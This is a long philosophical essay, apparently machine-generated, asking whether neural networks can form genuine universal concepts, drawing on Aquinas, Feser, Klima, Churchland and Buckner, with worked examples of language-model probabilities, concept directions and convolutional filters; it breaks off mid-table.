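# Can Neural Networks Form Genuine Universal Concepts?

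## What is abstraction of a universal concept, and what does a neural network compute?

A universal concept applies to every case of its kind. The concept of a triangle covers all triangles, including those nobody will ever draw, and the concept of justice covers all just acts. People form such concepts from a limited number of cases by leaving out what differs among them, a process traditionally called abstraction.

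An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers, using settings it learns from examples. Philosophers disagree about whether such a program can have universal concepts. Some, many of them in the tradition of Aristotle, think that grasping a universal differs in kind from any calculation, however good its results. Their opponents think that a system has a concept if something inside it performs the functions of a concept, and that a chip could do this as well as a brain.

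The Catholic Church recently took a position close to the first one in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican note on how artificial intelligence relates to human intelligence. Tornielli (2025), in *AI*, a comment in *L'Osservatore Romano*, took its message to be that AI is a tool which "performs tasks, but it does not think". Most of the philosophical case for this claim is much older than computers, and it starts from a puzzle about what things have in common.

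### Universals and particulars

A particular is a single thing, such as this apple or that chair, that can be in only one place at a time. A universal is what many particulars have in common, such as redness or triangularity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Universals* distinguishes the two by whether they can repeat. If a room holds twenty chairs that look alike, each chair is in its own spot, while the universal "chair" repeats around the room. If someone destroys one of two red apples, only one apple is left, but it would be odd to say that redness has shrunk.

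The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Medieval Problem of Universals* (2000) uses the theorem of Thales from school geometry to show why this matters for knowledge. The theorem states that if one side of a triangle is a diameter of a circle and the third corner lies on the circle, the angle at that corner is a right angle. If D is another point on a circle with centre C and diameter AB, then CA, CB and CD are equal because they are all radii. Triangles ACD and DCB therefore have two equal sides each, and so two equal angles each. This means that the angle at D in triangle ABD equals the sum of the angles at A and B. Since the three angles sum to 180 degrees, the angle at D is 90 degrees.

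That proof used one figure, but its conclusion covers infinitely many. Strictly speaking, it wasn't even about the figure on the page, whose lines are crooked and unequal under a magnifying glass. Plato's answer was that the proof is about a perfect triangle that can be grasped by the mind but can't be seen. But a perfect triangle must either have at least two equal sides or have none, and a triangle that serves as the model for all triangles can't do either, so there seems to be no such object. John Locke and George Berkeley later disagreed about much the same triangle. Even so, someone who follows the proof knows something about every triangle in a semicircle after looking at one inaccurate drawing.

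### Concept, image and word

Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, collects the traditional reasons for denying that a concept is a mental picture. One comes from the logician G. H. Joyce. Any circle you picture has a definite size, but your concept of a circle fits every circle. Another reason is that thought can be more precise than mental pictures. Most people can picture five trees in a row, hardly anyone can picture exactly fifty, and nobody can picture five million, yet we clearly understand the difference between 5,000,000 trees and 4,999,999. Descartes made the same point with a figure of 1,000 sides, which in imagination looks just like one of 1,002 sides.

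A concept isn't a word either. No picture seems to fit law or certainty, and people thinking about them may have only the sound or look of the word in mind. But the word "law" is linked to the concept by convention, and another language has a different word for the same concept.

Feser concludes from this that concepts can't be sensations, images, or any of the inner representations of cognitive science, including "distributed" ones, in which many units together represent something, as in a neural network. The examples of the circle and the trees show only that a concept is not a picture. A network can respond to circles using a list of numbers that doesn't depict a circle of any particular size, so the case against networks needs a further argument.

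Most cognitive scientists start from the other end. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the standard view in the field is that concepts are physical entities that carry meaning, much as printed words do, or data packets in a cable. Philosophers are more divided. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, list three main candidates for what a concept is:

- a mental representation, that is, an inner symbol out of which thoughts are built;
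- an ability, so that having the concept of a cat might amount to telling cats from other things and drawing certain inferences about them;
- an abstract object, roughly the meaning of a word, which exists whether or not anyone ever thinks of it.

How to look for a concept in a machine depends on what concepts are. If they are inner states, an engineer can look for one that plays the right role. If they are abilities, the engineer can test for them. If they are abstract objects, the question is whether the machine "grasps" one. Margolis and Laurence report the complaint that "grasping" is only a metaphor for a relation that still needs explaining. The complaint applies to humans as much as to machines.

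### Aquinas on how the mind abstracts

In *Does AI Think?*, Crespo (2024) returns to Aristotle's sketch of how the mind reaches a universal. Perception leaves memories, many memories of the same thing make up one experience, and from experience the mind arrives at the universal. On the reading Crespo follows, this last step is induction in Aristotle's sense, which is a way of forming the right concept rather than counting instances, and a learner doesn't need the full set of them.

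Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, worked out that last step in detail, mainly in the part of his *Summa Theologiae* headed *The Mode and Order of Intellective Understanding*. He begins with the senses, which work through bodily organs. Aquinas holds that matter makes a thing the particular individual it is. Whatever a bodily organ takes in is therefore individual too, so we see particular horses but never horse in general.

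From sensing comes the phantasm, the image that stays in the imagination when the horse has gone. It is still a likeness of one individual, and it still exists in a bodily organ. (Spalding, Stedman and colleagues (2014), in *Intentionality and the Aristotelian–Thomistic View of Concepts*, who recommend the whole account to modern psychologists, use "phantasm" for the power that stores sense data. In Aquinas it means the image.)

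Aquinas argues in *The Intellective Powers* that the phantasm can't simply stamp itself on the intellect, as colour acts on the eye. His argument rests on a difference between Plato and Aristotle. Plato's Forms exist apart from matter, so a mind can understand them as they are. Aristotle's forms exist only in material things, where they are only potentially understandable. Since only something already actual can make the potential actual, there must be a power on the side of the mind, the agent intellect, that makes these forms understandable. The eye needs no such power because colours are already visible. Aquinas compares the agent intellect to light and argues that each human soul has its own, even if it derives from a higher intellect. His evidence is that people notice themselves abstracting.

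For Aquinas, the agent intellect turns toward the phantasms, or images, and produces a new likeness in the receptive part of the intellect. He explicitly rejects the idea that a form moves from the phantasm to the intellect, the way a body moves from one place to another. The new likeness represents what the phantasms represent, but only its kind. From this likeness the intellect forms a definition, which is what the word "horse" signifies. The definition comes closest to what people now call a concept.

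Aquinas holds that we can think of horse without thinking of any particular horse, and make no mistake, even though every real horse is a particular one. He compares this to considering an apple's colour without paying attention to the apple. This is abstraction, and it involves no error, although it would be false to judge that the colour exists apart from the apple. How much abstraction can leave out depends on the subject. The concept of a human being leaves out this flesh and these bones, but it can't leave out flesh and bones altogether, because having them is part of being human. The concept of a triangle can leave out more, including hot and cold, hard and soft, and everything else about the material except that it has extent.

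On this account, the common nature exists only in individual things, such as particular human beings. Its universality, the fact that one thought relates to many individuals, exists in the intellect.

In the article headed *Whether the intellect can actually understand through the intelligible species*, Aquinas argues that people have to turn back to phantasms every time they understand something, so definitions alone are not enough for thought. His evidence is that damage to the organs of imagination or memory stops people from understanding even what they already knew, and that anyone who struggles to understand a thing makes up examples. Aquinas therefore expected brain injury to impair understanding, though many people would take findings of such impairment as an easy refutation of an immaterial intellect.

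On Aquinas's account, a neural network could have something like senses and phantasms, but it could not abstract universal concepts because it is entirely physical. This conclusion is only as strong as the premise that whatever happens in matter stays individual. Aquinas also argues that a power of abstraction must exist and says where it belongs, but he says much less about how it distinguishes what belongs to the nature of a horse from what merely happens to be true of the horses someone has met, which is what an engineer would most want to know.

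### Three views of universals

Everything so far has assumed that a common nature exists outside the mind for the mind to grasp, but many philosophers deny this. *Aquinas on the Problem of Universals* frames the modern question as whether distinct things belong to one kind because they share a universal. The answers fall into rough camps.

Realists think all triangles share something real, whether or not anyone thinks or talks about triangles. Plato put it outside space and time, and Aristotle's followers put it in the triangles themselves.

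Conceptualists say that generality exists only in minds, as general concepts. On their view, two apples count as alike in colour because one concept covers both.

Nominalists say that only particular things exist and that the word "red" is general simply because it is true of many of them. Some add that the resemblance between red things is a basic fact that has no further explanation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that these labels are crude, and Aquinas shows why, since he puts the nature in things and its universality in the mind. The labels still make a large difference to the question about machines. Klima (2011), in *Indifference vs. Universality of Mental Representation in Ockham, Buridan and Aquinas*, compares Aquinas with William of Ockham, the fourteenth-century founder of the nominalist school. For Ockham, a universal concept is a single thing that is universal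 because it stands for many things indifferently. Klima illustrates this with a camera pointed at one of two identical eggs. While the camera runs, the picture on the screen is a picture of that egg because that egg is causing it. If we freeze the picture and take the egg away, the picture becomes a universal representation in Ockham's sense, because it fits either egg equally well.

If a neural network replaces the screen, Ockham's standard looks easy to meet, because an inner state that responds in the same way to every egg would be enough, or nearly enough. Klima thinks this standard is too easy, because the frozen picture fits an egg-shaped piece of marble just as well. He prefers Aquinas's standard, on which abstraction removes detail but also adds information about what makes an egg an egg. That information holds even for eggs nobody has examined, and people gather it over generations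 and pass it on in language. Described this way, it is a standard one could imagine testing a machine against. Aquinas separately claims that the intellect uses no bodily organ, and a machine could not pass any test for that.

Crespo concludes that AI does not think, but this conclusion depends on his conception of thinking. He says that AI has a "nominalist foot" because it combines signs without going on to what they mean. He writes that AI does think if thinking is turning data into signs and processing them, but not if thinking is getting at the essences of things, which is the view he holds.

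A view about universals affects how much a machine would have to do to form a universal concept, but it doesn't settle alone whether a machine can. A realist might hold that triangularity really exists in triangles and that a network's inner state can track it. A nominalist might hold that machines have no concepts for a reason unrelated to universals, such as that they aren't alive.

### What a language model computes

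The current argument centres on language models, networks whose basic operation is to predict the next piece of a text. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of usually thousands of numbers. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them.

The vectors then go through a stack of layers, often dozens. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer first adds a weighted blend of information from earlier positions to the vector at each position. The vector at the word "sides" can therefore depend on the word "triangle" a few words before. The layer then passes each vector through a set of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing any negative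 number with zero. The outputs of the units at one layer, for one input, make up an activation vector.

After the last layer the program computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The formula is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $e$ is about 2.718. Suppose the text so far is "The number of sides of a triangle is", and suppose, to keep the sums short, that the vocabulary holds only three words. "Three" scores 4, "four" scores 2 and "red" scores 0. Raising $e$ to these powers gives about 54.6, 7.39 and 1, which add up to about 63. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (they add up to 1.01 only because of rounding). Only the gaps between the scores matter. Scores of 14, 12 and 10 would give the same result.

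To produce text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the calculation again. Training uses the same probabilities. If the next word in a real text was "three", the error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of 0.87, or about 0.14. If it was "red", the error is about 4.14. The training procedure adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the error, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Developers usually then train the network further on chosen answers and tasks.

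The 0.87 is a probability about the next word, not the share of triangles that have three sides. The network produces it at the very end, and very different processes could lead to it. The training text might have contained that sentence thousands of times, or the network's layers might have computed something about triangles. Because the 0.87 doesn't show which happened, it doesn't justify the conclusion critics sometimes draw, that a system which deals in likely words can't deal in universals. Finding out which happened requires looking at the activation vectors.

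### A concept as a direction

Researchers who search a network's activations for a concept often look for it as a direction. Real activation vectors have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show how this method works.

Suppose a researcher gives a network four inputs, two about triangles and two about something else, and records a vector for each. The triangle inputs give (3,1) and (3,3), which average to (3,2). The other inputs give (1,1) and (1,3), which average to (1,2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2,0), the candidate direction for "triangle".

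We classify a new case by multiplying each of its coordinates by the matching coordinate of the direction, (2,0), and adding the results. The point halfway between the two averages, (2,2), gives 2 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 4, so 4 is a natural cut-off. A new case at (4,9) gives 2 × 4 + 0 × 9 = 8 and counts as positive. So does (4,−500), because the second coordinate is multiplied by 0 and doesn't affect the result.

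If abstraction means leaving out what differs, these few lines of arithmetic have done some of it. Every example had a definite second coordinate, just as every drawn circle has a definite size, and the procedure left that coordinate out because it varied in the same way among the positive and negative cases. What remains applies to any number of new cases, including cases far from the original four.

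The sample determines which coordinate the procedure drops. If the positive cases had been (3,3) and (3,5), with the same negative cases as before, the averages would be (3,4) and (1,2), the direction would be (2,2), and the cut-off would be 10. A case at (1,9) would then score 20 and count as a triangle, although its first coordinate is exactly that of the negative cases. The procedure drops whatever happens not to separate the two groups in the sample, whereas Aquinas's intellect drops what does not belong to the nature of the thing. Both may drop the same features if someone chooses the sample well.

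A related problem is that the direction may fit more than one concept. If the two inputs about triangles were also the only two that mentioned red ink, (2,0) would fit "red" exactly as well as "triangle". Klima's marble egg example raises the same problem. More examples would help distinguish these two concepts, but it is harder to say whether they could ever rule out every rival.

The direction also gives scores on a sliding scale, where (4,9) gets 8 and the original triangles get 6, but being a triangle does not come in degrees. The yes-or-no answer came from the cut-off, which the researcher chose. The researcher also sorted the examples into triangles and others before the calculation began, so the calculation relied on a human concept from the start. The network itself may not use the direction at all. Testing this requires a causal intervention, which means deliberately changing the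 activation vector along that direction and seeing whether the network's output changes to match.

### Cannot, do not, cannot tell

People who say that neural networks lack universal concepts may mean that networks cannot abstract in principle, that present networks do not abstract, or that nobody can tell whether they do. They often switch between these claims.

Crespo's survey of experts mixes claims about current machines with claims about all machines, present and future. He cites Melanie Mitchell, who wrote in 2019 that AI lacks the human capacities for abstraction and analogy. As he reports it, her claim is about what machines can do, so it needs rechecking as they change. He also cites Stanley Jaki, who held in 1969 that only human beings can capture universal concepts, which is a claim that covers all machines. Crespo quotes Margaret Boden on "today's computers", but she explains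 their limits by saying that mind requires life and that AI cannot have the metabolism life requires. If she is right, the same limits apply to future computers.

If neural networks cannot abstract, then present ones do not. The converse does not hold, because present networks might fail for ordinary reasons, such as bad training data, and later ones might succeed. The claim that nobody can tell whether networks abstract is about evidence, and it is hard to reconcile with confidence in either of the other two claims. For example, someone with a sound proof that networks cannot abstract can tell that they do not.

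These claims rest on the two views introduced at the beginning. The difference-in-kind view is that no formal, geometric or statistical operation can amount to grasping a universal, however good its results. The functional view is that a system has a concept if its states play the role that a concept plays, whatever the system consists of. Psychologists already work with a similar view. Spalding and colleagues, who are critics of this approach, say their field's default theory defines mental states by the role they play in explaining how people think, and does not insist on tying each state to a brain structure. The functional view doesn't imply that any existing network has concepts. Someone who holds it can agree that a particular network does not abstract if nothing in that network plays the role of a concept.

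Two kinds of equivalence help clarify how much of a mind a network would have to match. Two systems have output equivalence if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They have organisational equivalence if they also reach those outputs through internal steps with the same structure.

Two machines could sort polygons into triangles and others by different methods. One counts the corners and accepts a figure if there are three. The other measures the inside angles and accepts a figure if they add up to 180 degrees. The inside angles of a polygon with $n$ sides always add up to $(n-2) \times 180$ degrees, so the machines agree on every possible polygon. They have output equivalence without organisational equivalence. A corner-counter made of brass cogs would have both kinds of equivalence with one made of silicon if it followed the same steps.

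On the difference-in-kind view, neither output equivalence nor organisational equivalence is enough, because a machine could match a geometer's every answer and every inner step and still grasp nothing. On the functional view, a machine that is organisationally equivalent to a mind with the concept has the concept too, provided that the steps they share include those that make up the concept's role. Whether output equivalence is also enough depends on whether that role includes the steps that lead to an answer, and people who hold the functional view disagree about that.

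## Can a particular pattern of numbers be the grasp of something universal?

The oldest argument for the difference-in-kind view is that a concept is general, whereas anything made of matter is one particular thing, so nothing made of matter can be a concept. If the argument works, it applies to any neural network, regardless of its size or how well it performs.

### The argument in steps

Aquinas gives his version in *Whether the soul is composed of matter and form*, an article of the *Summa Theologiae*. It runs roughly like this:

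1. To know a thing is to have its form in oneself, the form being what makes it the kind of thing it is.
2. Whatever receives a form receives it in a way that fits the receiver.
3. Matter makes forms individual. A knower with matter in its makeup would therefore receive only individual forms and know only individual things, as the senses do.
4. The intellect knows a stone simply as a stone, and not just as this stone.
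5. So the intellect has no matter in its makeup.

Someone who doesn't already think of knowing as taking in a form has little reason to accept the first three steps. The comparison with the senses doesn't help much either. Eyes are bodily and take in only individuals, but that doesn't show that every material thing is limited in the same way.

Feser argues in a way that needs less of this theory:

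1. The concept of a circle applies to every possible circle.
2. Any material representation of a circle is one particular thing, with a place and a physical makeup of its own.
3. Nothing particular in that way has the universality that the concept has.
4. So no material representation is the concept of a circle.

Feser imagines that whenever people thought about circles, their neurons fired in the shape of a circle. He infers that this pattern would lack the universality of the concept, because it would be just one more circle, of a certain size and in a certain skull. It would also be an imperfect circle, and its shape would fit an oval or a figure with 1,000 sides about as well.

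No mental image is sharp enough to distinguish Descartes's figure with 1,000 sides from a circle. If a regular one is 20 centimetres across, its sides never stray more than about half a thousandth of a millimetre from the circle through its corners. Feser adds that someone who could see your mental imagery through a helmet might take your image for a circle, or for a figure with 10,000 sides, while you would have no doubt about which figure you were thinking of.

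But a computer can distinguish Descartes's 1,000-sided figure from a 1,002-sided one with a row of ten switches, since 1,000 in binary is 1111101000 and 1,002 is 1111101010.

### Codes and activation vectors

Feser thinks that replacing pictures with codes makes the problem worse. A drawn circle at least resembles other circles. The philosopher Jerry Fodor took thoughts to be sentences written in the brain, but such sentences would resemble what they are about no more than the word "law" resembles law. Maps resemble what they represent less than pictures do, but more than sentences do.

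Feser gives no separate argument about distributed representations, but one is easy to construct. An activation vector that a network produces when it processes text about triangles doesn't look like a triangle. It occurs in one machine at one moment, and nothing in the numbers alone connects them to triangles.

If universals can repeat and particulars can't, then an activation vector seems to be a universal, but being repeatable doesn't make it a concept. The same list of numbers can occur twice in one computer, or in a thousand copies of the program at once, and only the voltages that hold the numbers on a given occasion are particular. A wallpaper pattern also repeats, and it isn't a concept of anything. To be the concept of a triangle, a vector would have to apply to triangles, and repetition only produces more copies of the vector.

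So being universal is different from representing something universal. This distinction is a serious problem for step 3 of Feser's argument, though it doesn't show that any theory of networks is correct.

### Particular words with general meanings

The word "triangle" on a printed page is a small amount of ink in one place, and it applies to every triangle there is. A particular material thing can therefore be general in what it means, and step 3 looks false as it stands. (Someone might answer that the general thing is the word as a type, and not the ink. Klima, who defends Aquinas, makes fun of this idea. He can see the words on his own sheet of paper, he writes, but he has no clue where to look for the "type-words".)

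Robert Pasnau, a historian of medieval philosophy, accuses Aquinas of the content fallacy, his term for confusing what a thought is about with what the thought is like. In Feser's example, Bob is thinking about a red sports car, but it doesn't follow that his thought is red. *The Immaterial Soul and Its Discontents* (O'Callaghan, 2015) uses the example of a painted pipe, which nobody can smoke. In the same way, a thought about something universal and immaterial needn't be universal or immaterial.

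Medieval philosophers also objected to this part of Aquinas. *From Semantics to the Philosophy of Mind* (Klima, 2016) answers objections from Duns Scotus, Ockham and John Buridan, and argues that Aquinas doesn't have to commit the fallacy Pasnau accuses him of. Klima and Pasnau had already debated the subject in papers reprinted in *The Immateriality of the Human Mind, the Semantics of Analogy* (Klima and Hall, 2011). Klima defended two of Aquinas's proofs, one from the range of what the intellect can think about and one from the universality of what it thinks about. Pasnau called the first invalid and the second unsound.

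O'Callaghan raises a further difficulty, although he aims it at a different target. Thinking about dogs today is a different act from thinking about dogs yesterday, so acts of thought are particulars, whether or not they are material. If being particular were enough to stop something from being a grasp of the universal, immaterial thoughts would be ruled out along with neurons. Feser therefore has to claim that only *material* particularity prevents this, which requires something like Aquinas's theory of matter after all.

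### What Thomists reply

On Feser's reading, Aquinas finds the same property in thoughts and their objects, rather than inferring that thoughts have it because their objects do. The universal circle applies to every circle, and so do our thoughts about circles. The universal couldn't do this if it were material, so the thoughts couldn't either.

That argument is valid if "applies to" means the same thing throughout, but it doesn't seem to. The universal applies to circles because each of them has it, that is, each is circular. A thought applies to circles by being about them, and no circle has the thought. It is fairly clear that no lump of matter could be shared by all circles, but Pasnau and Feser disagree on whether one could be *about* all circles.

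The philosopher John Haldane accepts Pasnau's charge and tries to repair the argument by identifying a thought with its content. If the two are the same, the argument can't be confusing them. O'Callaghan objects that the concept of a dog includes being able to bark, so an act of thinking about dogs would also be able to bark. The repair would also turn each person's soul into an abstract universal, which Aquinas certainly didn't believe.

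O'Callaghan himself clears Aquinas of the confusion, but for a reason that doesn't help Feser. He says Aquinas holds that we think about the natures of stones and dogs as they exist in stones and dogs, and that universality belongs to the way such a nature exists in the mind, not to what we think about. *Whether our intellect understands corporeal and material things by abstraction from phantasms* gives good support for this reading. In it, Aquinas distinguishes how a thing exists from how someone understands it, and criticises Plato for supposing that whatever we consider abstractly must exist abstractly. Since Aquinas recognised this half of the confusion, he is unlikely to have fallen for the other half.

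But O'Callaghan also thinks readers have misunderstood the word "immaterial" in the article about the soul's composition. Aquinas concludes there only that the soul is a form and not the stuff that a form organises. In that sense the shape of a bronze ball is immaterial, and so is the soul of an oak tree. O'Callaghan concludes that the article contains no argument against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. If Aquinas has such an argument, it is in an earlier article about whether the soul can exist and act on its own, and O'Callaghan leaves open whether that argument succeeds. The organisation of a neural network would probably count as immaterial in the same sense as the ball's shape.

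Thomists would therefore do better to grant that ink can have a general meaning and ask where that meaning comes from. Ink means triangles only because people who already have the concept use it that way. Feser draws here on the logicians Francis Parker and Henry Veatch, who distinguished two kinds of sign. Smoke and a barber's pole are material signs, things in their own right that also signify something. A formal sign is nothing but a sign, and concepts are supposed to be formal signs. Some signs must simply be their meanings, because if all signs were material, we would have to explain each one by means of others, as a dictionary does, and we would never finish.

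This does show that something must have meaning without anyone interpreting it, but not that it is immaterial. On the functional view, an inner state gets its meaning from its causes and effects, so nobody has to interpret it. A word on the page is a poor model for such a state because the ink does nothing by itself.

### Triangle and trilateral

Feser borrows an argument from Haldane against theories that explain meaning by causes. Such a theory might say that a brain state means "triangle" because triangles typically cause it. A triangle is a figure with three angles, and a trilateral is a figure with three sides. Every triangle is a trilateral and vice versa, so trilaterals cause the state just as often. The concepts are still different, since it takes some geometry to work out that they apply to the same figures. Haldane concludes that the causes can't explain why the state is one concept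 and not the other. He thinks the problem is completely general, because there are indefinitely many ways of thinking about any one thing.

This is a strong objection to a theory that looks only at causes outside the head, but a weaker one if we can also look at the steps inside. Suppose a network has one state that depends on counting corners and another that depends on counting sides. The two counts agree for any closed figure with straight sides, but they disagree for the letter Z, which has three strokes and only two corners. Haldane's own evidence that the concepts differ is that it takes reasoning to get from one to the other. That is a difference in how a thinker uses them, which is what the functional view would predict.

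Haldane could reply that the same problem comes up again for "corner" and "side". Feser makes a similar point when he writes that any set of material facts, including causal ones, fits more than one way of conceptualising them. If that is right, no amount of extra wiring will help. But the argument has then shifted from universality to whether physical facts can ever settle what something means, the subject of James Ross's argument from determinacy.

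### Churchland's activation space

By contrast, the materialist philosopher Paul Churchland proposes in *Plato's Camera* (2012) that a physical brain captures abstract universals through patterns of numbers.

Like the two-number vectors for "triangle", the activity of two neurons can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. The activity of a million neurons, which Feser notes is the size of one perceptual representation in Churchland's book, is likewise a point in a space with a million dimensions. Learning divides this space into regions, so that similar things produce points that lie close together. Seeing one dog produces a single point, while the concept of a dog corresponds to a region.

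Churchland can therefore answer the argument from universality by agreeing that every pattern of activity is a particular event but denying that any one pattern is the concept. The region also contains points that no dog has yet produced, so it already covers dogs that nobody has met. A Thomist can object that the connections between neurons, which fix where the regions lie, are just as particular as the patterns. That is true, but the argument then depends again on the disputed claim that something particular cannot be general in meaning.

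Feser mainly replies that Churchland has changed the subject. Philosophers have usually taken knowledge to consist of judgments, which are true or false and follow from or contradict one another. Churchland instead makes the activation pattern the basic unit, and he accepts that such patterns aren't true in the ordinary sense in which "snow is white" is true if snow is white. Feser asks why anyone should call these patterns cognition, any more than the flexing of a tendon or the secretion of bile.

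He has a point about judgment. Someone who has followed the proof that a triangle in a semicircle has a right angle now believes something true about all such triangles, which is different from sorting figures into regions. An account of thought that omits truth misses much of what people do with universals.

As a reply about concepts, though, this fails, because the concept of a triangle isn't true or false either. Feser himself describes thinking as forming concepts and then combining them into judgments, so a region's lack of a truth value can't count against its being a concept. Someone could accept Churchland's regions as concepts and add an account of judgment, which Churchland didn't give. The comparison with bile is also unfair, because bile doesn't vary with the kind of thing a person is looking at in a way that lets them tell dogs from cats.

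Feser's other reply concerns Churchland's comparison of the activation space to a road map, whose lines stand in the same relations to one another as the roads do. Feser points out that nothing in the lines makes an inch stand for one mile rather than ten. Printing a scale in the corner only adds more ink that needs a meaning. He concludes that Churchland's maps are phantasms, the sensory images that Aquinas always took to be bodily, and that they are no closer to being concepts.

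This seems right for a map lying in a drawer. But a car that steers by the map will stay on the road if it drives one mile for every inch before turning, and end up in a field if it drives ten. The map's use therefore narrows down what it can mean, though it remains to be shown that only one meaning is left.

Churchland still needs to explain why the regions end up in the right places. The sample determines where a region forms, just as it determined the direction for "triangle", so if every dog someone had seen wore a collar, the region might fit collars as well as it fits dogs. Cameron Buckner tries to give a better account with his theory that abstraction is a learned transformation of examples. Without an explanation of this kind, the geometry isn't enough to justify the phrase "captures universals".

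### The argument applies to brains too

The second step of the argument from universality applies to every material representation, including patterns of firing neurons as well as patterns of voltages in a computer. If the argument is sound, no brain state is a grasp of the universal either. Recordings from human neurons could then show what happens in the brain while somebody uses a concept, but they could never show the concept itself.

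This is Feser's own conclusion. He holds that we normally need a brain to think, but that a brain is not enough. He compares a thought to a sentence, which needs ink or sound to carry it although its meaning is neither. His position is therefore consistent, but someone who thinks that the brain alone produces human thought can't also say that a network lacks concepts because its states are particular and physical. That person needs a reason that applies to networks but not to neurons, such as a lack of the right kind of learning or of contact with the world.

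### Could a chatbot have a rational soul?

Human beings are made of matter too, so the argument shows at most that material things can't grasp universals by material means alone. That leaves open the odd possibility that a chatbot grasps them through an immaterial power. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a software developer at Google, told the *Washington Post* that the company's chatbot LaMDA had a soul, and Thomist principles seem at first to offer some support. Some Thomists regard predication, which applies a general term to a particular thing, as the clearest sign that a speaker knows universals, and chatbots routinely produce predications such as "this book is blue". These Thomists also hold that whatever knows universals must have an immaterial power.

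Gyula Klima, by contrast, argues that any computer processes information in a material medium, so if Aquinas is right, the information can be universal only secondhand, through the human concepts behind it. But this assumes that the computer has nothing except its material medium. Someone who examined a human brain the same way wouldn't find an immaterial intellect either, and Thomists don't conclude that humans lack one.

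A more promising reply is that a chatbot doesn't really predicate at all, however good its sentences are. For Aquinas, we get our universals by abstracting them from things we have met through the senses, and a program that only continues text in likely ways has no input but text. This is a reason to deny souls to text-only chatbots, but a much weaker reason to deny them to a network that learns from cameras or controls a robot. A Thomist who wants to exclude those networks too has to explain why what they do with their input isn't abstraction.

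Stedman (2021), in *Cognitive Science Models*, comes closest to doing so. He thinks computers can to some degree simulate the way the senses and the imagination put an image together, and that the result is similar to a phantasm. At this level he finds the Thomist account and the network models compatible. He thinks concepts are different, because he takes the intellect to be immaterial and whatever a network represents to be material.

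Stedman also offers empirical evidence. He reports that in one well-known simulation, a network needed 250 rounds of training to tell a daisy from a canary, and 2,500 once a rose was added. Children can learn the name of a two-wheeled vehicle from one or a few examples. This may well show that those networks learned differently from children. But it adds nothing to his argument from universality, because a network that learned from a single example would be just as material as one that needed thousands, and the question is whether a material thing can have a concept at all.

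In *Virtuous AI*, Tabaczek (2024) uses a different distinction, taken from Aquinas, between knowledge, which is drawing correct conclusions from premises, and understanding, which is directly grasping first principles, such as that good is to be pursued and evil avoided. Tabaczek says one could argue that AI has knowledge in this sense. He thinks there is reasonable doubt whether AI can develop understanding, and he concludes that understanding is specifically human. The doubt is fair, but it is far from enough to establish that conclusion.

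Thomists have another argument, which doesn't depend on universality. Feser regards a computer as an artefact, whose functions come from its designers and users, whereas a living thing has its functions by nature. If that distinction holds, it separates people from chatbots, which the argument about circles can't do because both people and chatbots have particular, material insides.

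## Can abstraction be explained as a learned transformation of examples?

The general idea of a triangle has to cover triangles with three equal sides, two equal sides or none. In 1690 John Locke wrote that it must therefore be "all and none of these at once", and added that such a thing cannot exist. He meant to show how hard abstraction is, but Berkeley, in *The Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), concluded that nobody has ever formed such an idea.

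Berkeley thought that we can only sense or imagine ideas, and that every idea therefore has a full set of properties. UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise* quote his example of a man, whom Berkeley always imagined as having some colour, being straight or crooked, and being tall, short or middling. Berkeley also asked whether two children must really tack together countless inconsistencies before they can chat about sugar-plums.

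His alternative was that an ordinary, particular idea becomes general by standing for all others of the same sort. A geometer draws one triangle and attends only to its being a triangle. The proof about the triangle in a semicircle fits this well, since it relies on three radii being equal and never on how long they are. (Brook (2012), in *Berkeley and Proof in Geometry*, argues that Berkeley can't say this, because on his view of extension there are no Euclidean triangles to attend to.)

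David Hume, in his *Treatise* (1739), called Berkeley's proposal one of the most valuable discoveries of recent years. He added that the mind can't separate a line's precise length from the line, because the two are not different. He also described how a particular idea could serve as a general one. The word "triangle" brings one triangle to mind, along with a readiness to recall others. If someone then claims that all triangles have equal angles, we recall a scalene triangle and see that the claim is false. But Hume couldn't explain how we recall the right examples when we need them, and he attributed this to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

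### Unfolding the paper

Buckner (2018), in *Empiricism without Magic*, tries to explain abstraction through a mechanism he finds in deep convolutional networks. Engineers developed this type of neural network mainly to recognise images.

A chair looks very different from the front than from above. A photograph of a cat's face may be closer, pixel by pixel, to a photograph of a dog's face than to one of the same cat from behind. Engineers call size, position and angle "nuisance variables" because they change the picture but not the object it shows. The same few variables make it harder to recognize chairs, cats and triangles.

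Churchland's account of the brain treats every picture as a point in a space. The points for cats and dogs don't start out in two separate regions. The neuroscientist James DiCarlo and his colleagues compared them to sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. Buckner uses the term "transformational abstraction" for a series of operations, learned from examples, that unfolds the sheets until a simple boundary can separate them. Geometric operations can turn any triangle into any other by stretching, rotating and slanting it. Buckner thinks this is more than abstraction needs, since the triangles only have to end up closer to one another than to squares.

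On this account, abstraction comes in degrees and depends on a task. One representation is more abstract than another if it tolerates more of the variation that interferes with the classifications somebody wants to make. Aquinas would have objected to tying abstraction to somebody's purposes, because he thought that what the intellect leaves out in forming the concept of a horse depends on the nature of the horse.

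### Filters, rectification and pooling

A typical layer of a convolutional network performs three operations. A picture with one row of seven pixels, each 0 for dark or 1 for light, can illustrate them.

A filter is a small set of weights that the program slides along the row, multiplying and adding at each step. The weights (−1, 1) subtract each pixel from its neighbour on the right. The result is 1 where dark turns to light, −1 where light turns to dark, and 0 where nothing changes. Rectification then replaces every negative number with 0. Finally, pooling divides the results into groups, here of three, and keeps only the largest number in each.

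| Stage | A light band | The same band, one pixel to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 |
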